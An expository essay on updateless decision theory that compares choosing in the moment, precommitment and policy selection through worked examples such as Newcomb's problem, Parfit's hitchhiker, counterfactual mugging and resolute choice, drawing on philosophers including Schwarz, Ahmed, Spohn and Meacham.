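# Precommitment, policy selection and coordination in updateless decision theory

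## The decision problems on which the three modes disagree

Updateless decision theory is a family of proposals about rational choice, on which an agent should follow whichever plan looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if it has since learned something that makes the plan look bad. The name goes back to a scheme that Wei Dai put forward in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. The idea matters mostly where somebody else can predict what the agent will do. Its two rivals are to choose when the moment comes, using everything the agent knows by then, and to foresee the moment and bind oneself beforehand, for example with a contract. In most of ordinary life all three lead to the same act, so the problems that distinguish them are rather artificial.

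### Expected utility, observations and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone about to go for a long walk, who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. Her two possible acts are taking it and leaving it. The weather is a state, something outside her control. The act and the state together determine the outcome, which is that she stays dry without carrying an umbrella, stays dry but has to carry one, or gets wet. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that these outcomes have utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for her and that the chance of rain is 30%. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, because she gets 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she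 should take it.

Now suppose she looks at the sky before she decides. What she sees is an observation, and the probabilities she held before looking are her prior. Say 40% of mornings are dark, and it rains on 60% of dark mornings and 10% of clear ones, so the overall chance of rain is still 30%. She can now choose among four policies, which are rules that assign an act to each possible observation. Under her prior, always taking the umbrella is worth 8 and never taking it is worth 7. Taking it only under a dark sky is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6, and taking it only under a clear sky is worth 6.4.

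If she makes no plan, looks up, and then picks the better act for the sky she sees, she ends up doing exactly what the best policy prescribes. This is no accident. The value of a policy here is a sum with one term for each observation:

value of policy = Σ P(observation) × (expected utility, given that observation, of the act the policy assigns to it)

Her act under a dark sky doesn't affect the outcome under a clear one, and her plans don't affect how often the sky is dark. So she can maximise each term separately, once she has seen the sky. If either condition fails, the best policy can include an act that looks wrong at the time.

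One more distinction has to be in place first. "The probability of a state if one performs an act" is ambiguous, and the two readings give two theories. In evidential decision theory, the agent judges an act by what it indicates about the world:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of state S given act A. In causal decision theory, the agent judges an act by what it would bring about:

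EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

Here A > S means that if the agent were to do A, S would obtain. If the act has no influence on S, the probability of A > S is just the probability of S. The same encyclopedia's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the formula to a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker. Other causal theorists use different formal methods but reach the same verdicts in the problems below. In either formula, an agent that has made an observation uses probabilities updated on that observation.

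The evidential and causal formulas give different answers in a case by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which appears in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he mildly prefers graduate school. Choosing it would be evidence that he has the gene, so by a plain application of the evidential formula he should choose baseball, reasoning that Nozick called "perfectly wild". But his choice cannot change who his father was, so by the causal formula he should choose graduate school.

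### Newcomb's problem

That verdict is much harder to apply to the puzzle that Nozick introduced in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The being put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent chooses after the prediction has been made.

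| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the predictor's accuracy at 99% and, in all three problems, count a dollar as a unit of utility. On the evidential formula, taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner's column worked out that, on this formula, taking one box is worth more whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

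The causal formula does not use the predictor's accuracy. Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice has no influence on q, so taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth the same plus $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 in each column of the table, which decision theorists call dominance.

Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Nozick, who went through the letters for Gardner, warned against reading the two-box argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, since its supporters expect to get $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is right.

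The agent in this problem learns nothing about the opaque box before choosing, so "take one box" is both an act and a complete policy, and the dispute does not involve revising beliefs on an observation. An evidential agent can take one box even when it chooses in the moment. For a causal agent, the timing matters. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, it will bind itself to taking one box if it can do so before the predictor makes her prediction, because the commitment then helps cause the million to be there.

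### Parfit's hitchhiker

Once the agent has seen something relevant, evidential reasoning in the moment no longer secures the larger payoff. The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises a large reward, payable on arrival, for a lift home. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell and refuses, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

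Deciding to keep his promise would get the man in the desert home, but Parfit argues that a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man can make this decision, it is because he believes he will not always be someone who never acts against his own interest.

Parfit gave no figures. Later versions raise the stakes and vary the price. In the version quoted in LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is close to dying of thirst and the driver, an expert reader of faces, wants $100. This section uses Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, in which the ride costs $1,000, death in the desert is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. We assume that she also misjudges 1% of honest travellers. Evaluated from the desert, a policy of paying on arrival is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. A policy of refusing is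 worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000, since the 1% of liars whom the driver misreads lose nothing.

In the city the calculation changes, because the traveller now knows it is alive. Paying yields −$1,000 and refusing yields $0. A causal agent refuses because paying can no longer bring about the rescue. An evidential agent also refuses because, given that it is already in the city, refusing is no evidence that it was left behind. But the traveller's plan for what to do in the city affects its chance of getting there, unlike the walker's plan in the umbrella problem, which has no effect on the weather.

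Yudkowsky and Soares note that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the larger one only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. They observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect this is because refusing to pay someone who saved your life feels morally wrong in a way that taking an extra $1,000 does not.

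### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker pays for a ride already received, but in the problem Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent is asked to pay when it knows it will get nothing in return. Omega, who is always honest and predicts very well, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Dai's version reverses the sides and gives the agent a starting balance of $100.

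Dai wrote the problem as a short program. After heads, $100 leaves the balance if the agent's decision procedure, with "heads" as its input, returns "give $100". After tails, $10,000 enters the balance if the predictor's forecast of that same output is "give $100". The agent makes no choice on tails, so the only thing a policy has to settle is the answer on heads. With a perfect predictor the balances are these:

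| Policy | After heads | After tails | Expected balance before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the coin falls, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, and the policy of refusing is worth $100. The difference of $4,950 equals the expected gain in Nesov's post. Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Judged from the prior, it is better if it raises the chance of a "give $100" forecast by more than one percentage point, because a one-point increase adds ½ × 1% × $10,000 = $50 in expectation, which equals the expected cost of paying, ½ × $100.

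Once the agent sees the coin land heads, paying leaves it with $0 and refusing leaves it with $100. The payoffs for tails have not changed, but the probability of tails has fallen from one half to zero, so the $10,100 no longer affects the calculation. This is true of both the causal and the evidential formula, because both use probabilities updated on the observation, and no act can cause tails or be evidence for it when the agent knows the coin landed heads.

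Here the payoff breaks the umbrella pattern. Planning cannot affect how often the coin lands heads, but the agent's balance after tails depends on what it would have done after heads. The policy's value therefore no longer splits into one term that the agent can settle after heads and another that it can settle after tails.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The deal happens once, so the agent has no reputation to protect. He also asks the reader to assume that no other branch of reality has a counterpart who collects the $10,000. And the agent hears of the game only after the toss. With advance notice, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused Omega. Paying would then have been cheaper than refusing, even after heads.

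### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it would choose beforehand agrees with the acts it would choose along the way. LessWrong's reference entry on updateless decision theory gives a test for this. The agent gets an early chance to commit, and it fails if in any case it strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

The familiar failure is hyperbolic discounting, a model from behavioural economics in which the value of a reward is inversely proportional to its delay. A person who discounts this way values $100 in one week the same as $200 in two. A year ahead, they value the $200 nearly twice as much as the $100 that comes a week before it, so they plan to wait. Half a week before the smaller payment, they prefer the $100, because dividing each amount by its delay in weeks gives 200 for the $100 and 133 for the $200. Their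 preference reverses because the relative weight they give to the two dates changes as the dates approach. A constant discount rate would remove the reversal.

In counterfactual mugging, no such weight causes the reversal. A dollar is worth the same to the agent before and after the toss, delay doesn't affect the calculation, and the agent has made no mistake about the coin. Before the toss it preferred paying by $4,950. Afterward it prefers refusing by $100 because it has learned how the coin landed and updated its probabilities correctly, so more stable tastes would not prevent the reversal.

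The reversal comes at different times for different agents. According to LessWrong's entry, an evidential agent would commit to paying at any point until it sees the result, because it treats its decision as evidence of what Omega predicts. A causal agent would commit only before Omega has taken the scan or copy it uses for its prediction. After that, even if the coin hasn't landed, the agent's choice can't causally affect the prediction, so it expects to do $50 better by refusing. These verdicts assume that the agent gives no probability to being the simulation inside Omega's prediction.

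An agent that chooses in the moment judges its acts by what it knows after heads, so it keeps the $100. An agent that relies on precommitment pays if it bound itself in time. In Nesov's version it had no chance to, so it also keeps the money unless some broader commitment happens to cover the case. An agent that uses policy selection works out which policy was best as judged from the prior, as Dai's theory is meant to have it do, and pays without ever having promised to.

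## The case for choosing in the moment

An agent that chooses in the moment keeps its $100 in counterfactual mugging. People who favour this way of choosing think the agent is right to do so. On their view, a rational act is the best one available given everything the agent now believes, and once the coin has landed heads, no available act leads to the $10,000.

Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the view with a blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man has a secret that would ruin him, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The man is certain that he will never be in this position again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if the theory recommended a given act, and the man should refuse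 because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the demand has already arrived and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this is not much of an objection, since Yudkowsky and Soares would call paying irrational, and he doubts that either side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

This view allows for binding oneself, since signing a contract is also an act and is sometimes the best one available. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. But wishing later that one had committed doesn't change what is in the box. Suppose a man faces Newcomb's problem without having committed, and his opaque box is empty. If he had committed in time, he would probably have found $1,000,000 in it. If he now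 takes only the opaque box, as he would have done after committing, he gives up the $1,000 and gets nothing.

### When the modes agree

The umbrella example showed that choosing in the moment can cost nothing even by the standards of the prior. A more general formula shows what this depends on. Write f for a policy and f(x) for the act it assigns to observation x. The most general expression for the policy's value is

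V(f) = Σ P(x | f) × E(U | x, f)

The sum runs over all observations. P(x | f) is the probability of observing x if the agent has policy f, and E(U | x, f) is the expected utility once it has observed x. Both may depend on the whole policy, including what it prescribes for observations that never occur. If the policy makes no difference to what the agent will observe, and what happens after x depends only on the act taken at x, the expression reduces to the sum used for the umbrella:

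V(f) = Σ P(x) × EU(f(x) | x)

Each act then appears in one term only, so the largest possible value is

max over f of V(f) = Σ P(x) × (max over a of EU(a | x))

An agent that waits for x and then takes the best act thus follows the ex ante optimal policy without computing it. With ten possible observations and three acts, there are 59,049 policies, but the agent compares only the three acts available after it observes x.

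Parfit's hitchhiker breaks the first condition, because the traveller's policy affects whether it ever sees the city. Counterfactual mugging breaks the second. If h is the act that the policy prescribes for heads, then

V(h) = ½ × (balance after heads, given h) + ½ × (balance after tails, given h)

The act h appears in both terms, but an agent that has seen heads considers only the first. A defender of choosing in the moment can accept all of this algebra, since it shows when the best acts together form the best policy, but not whether to prefer the acts or the policy when they differ.

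### Learning before choosing

The same algebra underlies a theorem about the value of information. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. He took his opponents to hold that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, which would make both figures correct. I. J. Good answered him with the theorem in a 1967 note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

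Good compared choosing at once with making a free observation first. An agent that doesn't look has to take the same act whatever it would have seen, so the best it can expect is

max over a of Σ P(x) × EU(a | x)

An agent that looks first can expect

Σ P(x) × (max over a of EU(a | x))

A free look can't lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent can still take the act that does best overall, whatever it sees. It gains whenever it sees something that makes another act better. Looking and not looking have equal expected utility only if one act is best whatever the agent sees. The walker with the umbrella can expect at most 8 without looking and 8.6 with looking, so a free look at the sky is worth 0.6.

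*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, examines the proof's conditions. Making the observation must not itself reduce the agent's utility or affect the events that the success of the acts depends on. The agent must update by conditionalisation, which means replacing its probability for a hypothesis with the conditional probability given what it has learned. It must also know that it will update this way and then maximise expected utility.

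The agent must also learn exactly which of several mutually exclusive things is true. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the agent is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so it becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. At an even position it makes the opposite mistake. If a bet on either "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays $1, the agent would buy neither bet before looking. After a glance it always buys the losing one, so it does better not to look. The case depends on the contested idea that one can have evidence without knowing that one has it, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that this idea isn't obviously wrong.

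Their other counterexample involves no difficulty about evidence. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets settles the gambles, and the two options in each pair differ only in what they pay on the same eleven tickets. Someone who learns that one of those eleven was drawn then faces the same choice in both pairs, between a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. Whichever they prefer then, in one of the pairs they will be willing to take an option they had rejected before the draw. If such preferences are rational, which Ahmed and Salow leave undecided, then choosing after learning and choosing a policy beforehand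 can lead to different choices even without a predictor.

Ahmed and Salow think it is safer to advise people to make their act depend on the answer to a question, for example by programming a computer to place one bet if it rains and another if it doesn't. In effect, they recommend choosing a policy. The available policies include doing the same thing whatever the answer, so the best policy can't be worse than the best unconditional act.

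The theorem can also fail when a predictor is involved. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz lets the agent in Newcomb's problem look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has already taken into account how the agent will respond to this offer. An evidential agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, so it should expect about $1,000. If it declines to look and takes one box, it should expect about $1,000,000. It therefore turns down free information that is directly relevant to its choice.

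A causal agent can have reason to do the same. Suppose the predictor put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to check the window for rain, and otherwise put $2 in a white box. The agent may take only one box, and it thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't check, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 in expectation. If it does check, it will become confident that she foresaw this and will take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by the beliefs it held before checking. So it shouldn't check, although the weather has no bearing on the boxes. Good's theorem is thus a good argument for choosing late in ordinary life, but it helps little with the problems that divide the three modes, where its assumptions tend to fail.

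### Foreseeing one's own choices

An agent that knows it will choose in the moment can plan for this. In sophisticated choice, it works out what it will prefer at the last decision it will face, treats that choice as settled, and works backwards through the earlier decisions in the same way. A resolute agent would instead carry out its earlier plan because it had adopted that plan.

Game theorists solve many games backwards in this way. Schwarz's blackmail story, with invented payoffs, is an example. The blackmailer first decides whether to make a demand. If she does, her victim can either pay or expose her, but exposing her also reveals his own secret.

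| Outcome | Blackmailer | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | 0 | 0 |
| Demand, and the victim pays | 1 | −1 |
| Demand, and the victim exposes her | −5 | −10 |

The victim moves last. Once he has received a demand, he loses 1 if he pays and 10 if he exposes the blackmailer, so he will pay. The blackmailer foresees this and expects to gain 1 if she makes a demand and 0 if she keeps away, so she makes the demand.

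He would do better if she believed that he would expose her, because she would then keep away. Those two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party could gain by changing only its own strategy. She would get −5 by making a demand, and he loses nothing by his threat while she stays away. But if she made a demand anyway, he would not want to carry out the threat. Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must also be in equilibrium in every part of the game that begins at a later move, including parts that are never reached.

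LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory describes giving up this requirement as part of the idea behind the theory. Judged from the prior, a policy of exposing the blackmailer is worth −10 multiplied by the chance that she makes a demand anyway. A policy of paying is worth −1 if she is certain to make a demand of someone who pays. Exposing her is therefore the better policy as long as the chance that she makes a demand anyway is less than one in ten.

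Schwarz proposes pride as another way to get the same protection. A man with enough pride may prefer ruining them both to submitting. His payoffs then differ from those in the table, so exposing her is his best act when the demand comes, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would design a causal agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

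### Plans that an agent can choose but not carry out

Working backwards gives an agent a plan that it will follow, but this may not be the plan it would most like to follow. Schwarz discusses this gap in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, where a plan specifies an act at every choice point. A plan is rationally choosable if the agent could rationally pick it in a hypothetical decision whose options are whole plans. It is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each point. Schwarz argues that, for a causal agent, a plan can have one property without the other even if the agent's basic desires stay the same, it updates by conditionalisation, it knows that it will choose rationally, and it learns nothing between one choice and the next. One would expect the first three conditions to be enough to ensure that every plan has both properties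 or neither.

His example comes from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent faces Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before the box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25.

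| Plan | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

Taking one box and betting "accurate" does worse in both columns than taking both and betting "inaccurate". Taking both and betting "accurate" does worse in both columns than taking one and betting "inaccurate". A causal agent choosing among whole plans would therefore never bet on "accurate".

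If the agent makes its choices one at a time, it considers the bet first and, because it trusts the predictor, will bet on "accurate". An agent that then expects to take one box thinks the predictor foresaw this, and it compares $125 for one box with $25 for both. Taking one box is therefore a stable choice. Taking both is also stable, with an expected payoff of $25. Schwarz favours a version of causal decision theory that picks the best stable choice, so his agent takes one box and bets on "accurate", knowing that the opposite choice at both stages would have paid $175.

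In this version of the problem no plan is choosable, because leaning towards either of the surviving plans gives the agent a reason to switch to the other. Schwarz gets a cleaner failure by also letting the agent choose its boxes with a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee. The only choosable plan is then to toss the coin and bet on "inaccurate". The agent can't rationally carry out that plan, and instead carries out one it couldn't have chosen.

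Ahmed thinks such cases undermine the usual argument for taking both boxes. He argues that if one shouldn't choose an act that one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative, one shouldn't make such a sequence of choices either. Schwarz replies that the agent never controls the sequence, because it can't settle the bet when it picks its boxes or change the boxes when it bets. He compares the agent to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would both have done better by cooperating, though neither could bring that about alone. On his view, the agent should treat its later choices like another person's. This answer is consistent, but someone who gives it can no longer claim that an agent's rational choices will add up to its best plan whenever its desires are stable and its beliefs are in order.

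The mismatch doesn't make the agent poorer, though. If the predictor is right, choosing step by step earns $125, whereas tossing the coin and betting on "inaccurate" earns $75 on average. Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow* gives another case of this kind. Behind the left door is a transparent box with $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever she thinks the agent would take. If the agent has no idea which box that is, the causal formula gives "right, then black" and "right, then white" a value of $5 each, and "left" a value of $7. But if the agent goes through the right door, it will take one of the boxes, and it should expect to find the $10 in that box. In both cases, the problem comes from evaluating plans causally. Under the evidential formula, a plan would be evidence of the prediction, and in both problems the most valuable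 plan would be one that a step-by-step agent can carry out.

### The power to bind oneself

In other problems an agent does lose by choosing step by step, and would gain if it could force its later self to follow a plan. Schwarz calls this "binding", a term from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). According to Schwarz, that paper shows that binding would help in several puzzles involving infinity. Such a puzzle might consist of infinitely many offers, each worth $1, with a ruinous penalty for accepting infinitely many of them. Accepting any one offer never changes whether the agent accepts infinitely many, so each is worth accepting whatever happens with the others, and an agent that reasons this way accepts them all and is ruined.

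Schwarz reports, with some sympathy, their conclusion that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. The philosopher Christopher Meacham compares it to the suggestion that ideally rational agents need to be able to choose at random, which he considers clearly false but Schwarz has defended. If the conclusion is right, an agent that is ruined because it can't bind itself isn't ideally rational. It doesn't follow that any of its choices was wrong. It may have lacked a useful power, as a person may lack strength or money, and still have responded to each offer as well as it could.

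The power would not make the later act a rational choice either. Schwarz describes someone who has bound himself to take one box as having turned his later self into an automaton, which takes one box without deciding anything. Schwarz holds that nobody can rationally decide to take one box, though a rational agent might end up taking one.

Ahmed and Salow mention similar replies in the debate over people who would pay to avoid free information. Some philosophers say that such a person wastes nothing by paying, because the cheaper course was never really open to someone who would not have followed it through. Brian Hedden goes further and holds that rationality governs what a person does at each time, not their life as a whole. On his view, a series of rational choices can turn out badly for the person who makes them without the series being irrational. Ahmed, by contrast, demands that a sequence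 of choices meet the same standard as a single one, and much of the disagreement about plans is over which of them is right.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The main argument on the other side is that people who take only one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Nearly all of them leave with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000. Everyone can foresee this, so if taking both boxes is rational, why do the people who do it end up with so much less? Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, and according to Schwarz, it is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed's book discusses at length.

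The usual answer is that the predictor rewards a disposition, and the reward is in place before anyone acts. The person who takes one box had $1,001,000 available and left $1,000 of it, while the person who takes both had only $1,000 available and took it all. Schwarz makes the point with transparent boxes, where those who take both boxes do better among people who see a million and also among people who see that the larger box is empty. He grants that one can also compare how often each kind of person sees the million. That comparison is useful to an engineer deciding how to build an agent that will prosper over its lifetime, and the best design depends on the situations the agent will face.

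Schwarz describes a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge to show how much a disposition's profitability depends on which problems the agent faces. A demon puts $1 million in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty otherwise. Everyone should take both boxes here, but people committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, while those who would two-box in it get $1,001,000. Someone who doesn't know which of the two problems is more likely to come up can't tell which disposition is more profitable.

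A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the two problems are not equally likely. People constantly decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Schwarz answered that this may hold if people care only about money or pleasure, but real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. If the payoffs include these concerns, honouring someone's trust may already be the best act in the moment. The two problems also differ in that the money in Newcomb's problem depends on what the agent would do in that very problem, while in the Revenge it depends on what the agent would do in a different one. So the Revenge shows that no disposition is best in every problem, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is a bad disposition to have in Newcomb's problem itself.

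Evidential agents can face the same taunt. In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz imagines a pensioner who cares only about the money he can spend today. Every morning he plays a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the transparent box, $100 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. He also gets a daily pension, which is $1,000 if he took both boxes the day before and $100 if he took one. By the evidential formula, one box is worth $99 to him today and both are worth $11, so he takes one. He averages $199 a day, while a neighbour who always takes both averages $1,011. If asked why he isn't rich, the pensioner can say that yesterday's choice fixed today's pension and that nothing he does this morning will change it. Two-boxers give much the same answer when asked why they didn't get the million in the standard Newcomb's problem.

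## The case for committing in advance

The pensioner and the two-boxer both have the excuse that something earlier had already fixed how much they could get. People who recommend commitment accept this excuse and conclude that an agent should act earlier. Hardly anyone objects when the agent sees the problem coming and can easily bind itself. But people use "commitment" for at least four different things, and they disagree about whether the act that follows a commitment is rational.

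### Four kinds of commitment

The simplest kind of precommitment uses an external device. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, works through a more ordinary case. Friends in the country invite him to dinner, and he can go by taxi or in his own car. He expects to be drunk by the end of the evening and to think then that driving home is safe. While sober, he values taking taxis both ways at −40 and driving both ways at −50. Driving there and coming back by taxi would be best, at −30, but he knows that if his car is outside he will drive it home, so he takes a taxi there.

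The economist Robert Strotz distinguished precommitment of this sort from consistent planning, in which people choose only among plans they expect to follow. Spohn treats precommitment as one way of planning consistently, since the person arranges a situation in which they will do what they now want. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how such devices influence other people, for example by making a threat credible. None of this requires a special theory of the later act. Spohn takes a taxi home because his car isn't there, and an agent that would forfeit $1,000 by refusing Omega pays the $100 because that is cheaper.

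Spohn's general advice is to guard against moving to a point of view that one now regards as inferior, such as a drunk or forgetful one, and to seek superior ones, such as a better-informed one. Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit this advice well. The agent that has seen the coin land heads knows more than it did before, and its judgement is unimpaired. It has reason to bind itself beforehand because doing so affects Omega's forecast, and it would have this reason even if it trusted its later judgement completely.

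An agent can also change its own dispositions, so that it will later want to do the act or be unable to do anything else. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a robber who threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit thinks it is rational to take the drug, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. David Gauthier disagrees about cases like this because he thinks that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

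Spohn accepts the argument for taking both boxes when Newcomb's problem comes up once, but he suggests a milder change for an agent that will face it many times. Before the series begins, the agent can believe that its later choices will be correlated with the predictions. But when each choice arrives, it has to treat that prediction as independent of what it does. Spohn calls this a trap, and proposes that an agent that sees it should assign extra utility to taking one box in later rounds, to match what that act was worth when the agent still believed in the correlation. Taking one box is then rational by the agent's new utilities. Spohn admits that such a change may look miraculous, but he argues that insight can change a person's judgement of what is valuable, even if their motivation doesn't always follow.

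Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, needs neither a device nor a new desire, and McClennen regards carrying out the earlier plan as rational. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which this pays without any predictor. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The decision maker dislikes unknown odds. With invented figures, suppose she values a bet of $100 on red at $33.33 but one on black, or on yellow, at only $25. She can do either of two things:

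- She can take a bet now that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes her chance of winning exactly one third, so this is worth $34.33 to her.
- She can wait for the coin. She may then bet on red for $100, or take $2 plus a $100 bet on black after heads or on yellow after tails.

Waiting and then betting on black or yellow pays $1 more than the immediate bet whatever happens. But once the coin has landed, the odds on black or yellow are unknown again, and she will prefer red, which she values at $33.33, against $27 for black or yellow. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the immediate bet, giving up a guaranteed extra dollar. A resolute chooser waits and bets as she planned. An expected-utility maximiser wouldn't have this problem, because her preference between the two later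 bets wouldn't depend on whether the coin had landed.

Jaffray thinks the fundamental problem with resolute choice is explaining why the later self should cooperate. He offers only a partial answer, that a person's successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. He also tries a weaker arrangement, in which each self chooses only acts that belong to at least one undominated plan. This stops the person from ever paying to avoid information, but the acts together can still form a dominated plan.

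Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes how a decision might bind an agent through its authority, without setting off a mechanism that later takes control. The agent remains in rational control when it acts. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but would have to guide action from another. In the urn example, the woman sees the extra dollar when she compares whole plans, but when she has to act, she is looking at a bet with unknown odds.

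The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, makes this difficulty worse. A person is offered a large reward if, at midnight, they firmly intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make them sick for several hours, and they keep the reward whether or not they drink it. Someone who knows that they will have no reason to drink can't form the intention, so they don't get the reward. A resolute person forms the intention, gets the reward and drinks. Critics find it hard to believe that an act of will could do this, and Spohn tentatively suggests that a change in what the person values would explain it better.

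The remaining kind is a single commitment that covers every future case. The agent resolves to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, calls this "the great commitment" and compares it to telling oneself at night to get up early, which can be enough to get a person out of bed. The person later acts out of an attachment to being loyal to their past self.

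| Kind of commitment | What makes the later act happen | Is the later act rational? |
|---|---|---|
| External device | The alternatives are gone or cost more | Yes, by ordinary standards, if the agent still has a choice |
| Changed disposition | New desires, or an inability to do otherwise | Parfit: no. Gauthier: yes. Spohn: yes, by the new utilities |
| Resolve | The agent's earlier adoption of the plan | McClennen: yes |
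| General commitment | Attachment to doing what one would have committed to | Schmied: no |

### Binding oneself and sticking to a plan

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two of these kinds that are easy to confuse. An agent that can bind itself might have extra acts available, each of which leads straight to the outcome that some complete plan would have produced. Or it might have extra willpower, so that it always does what it planned. Meacham points out that willpower doesn't help an agent that always obeys standard decision theory. If its plan agrees with the theory at every step, the agent gets the same outcome it would have gotten without the extra willpower. If the plan includes a later act that violates the theory, the agent can't carry out the plan and still obey the theory. Someone who recommends resolve therefore needs a different theory of the later act,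 such as McClennen's.

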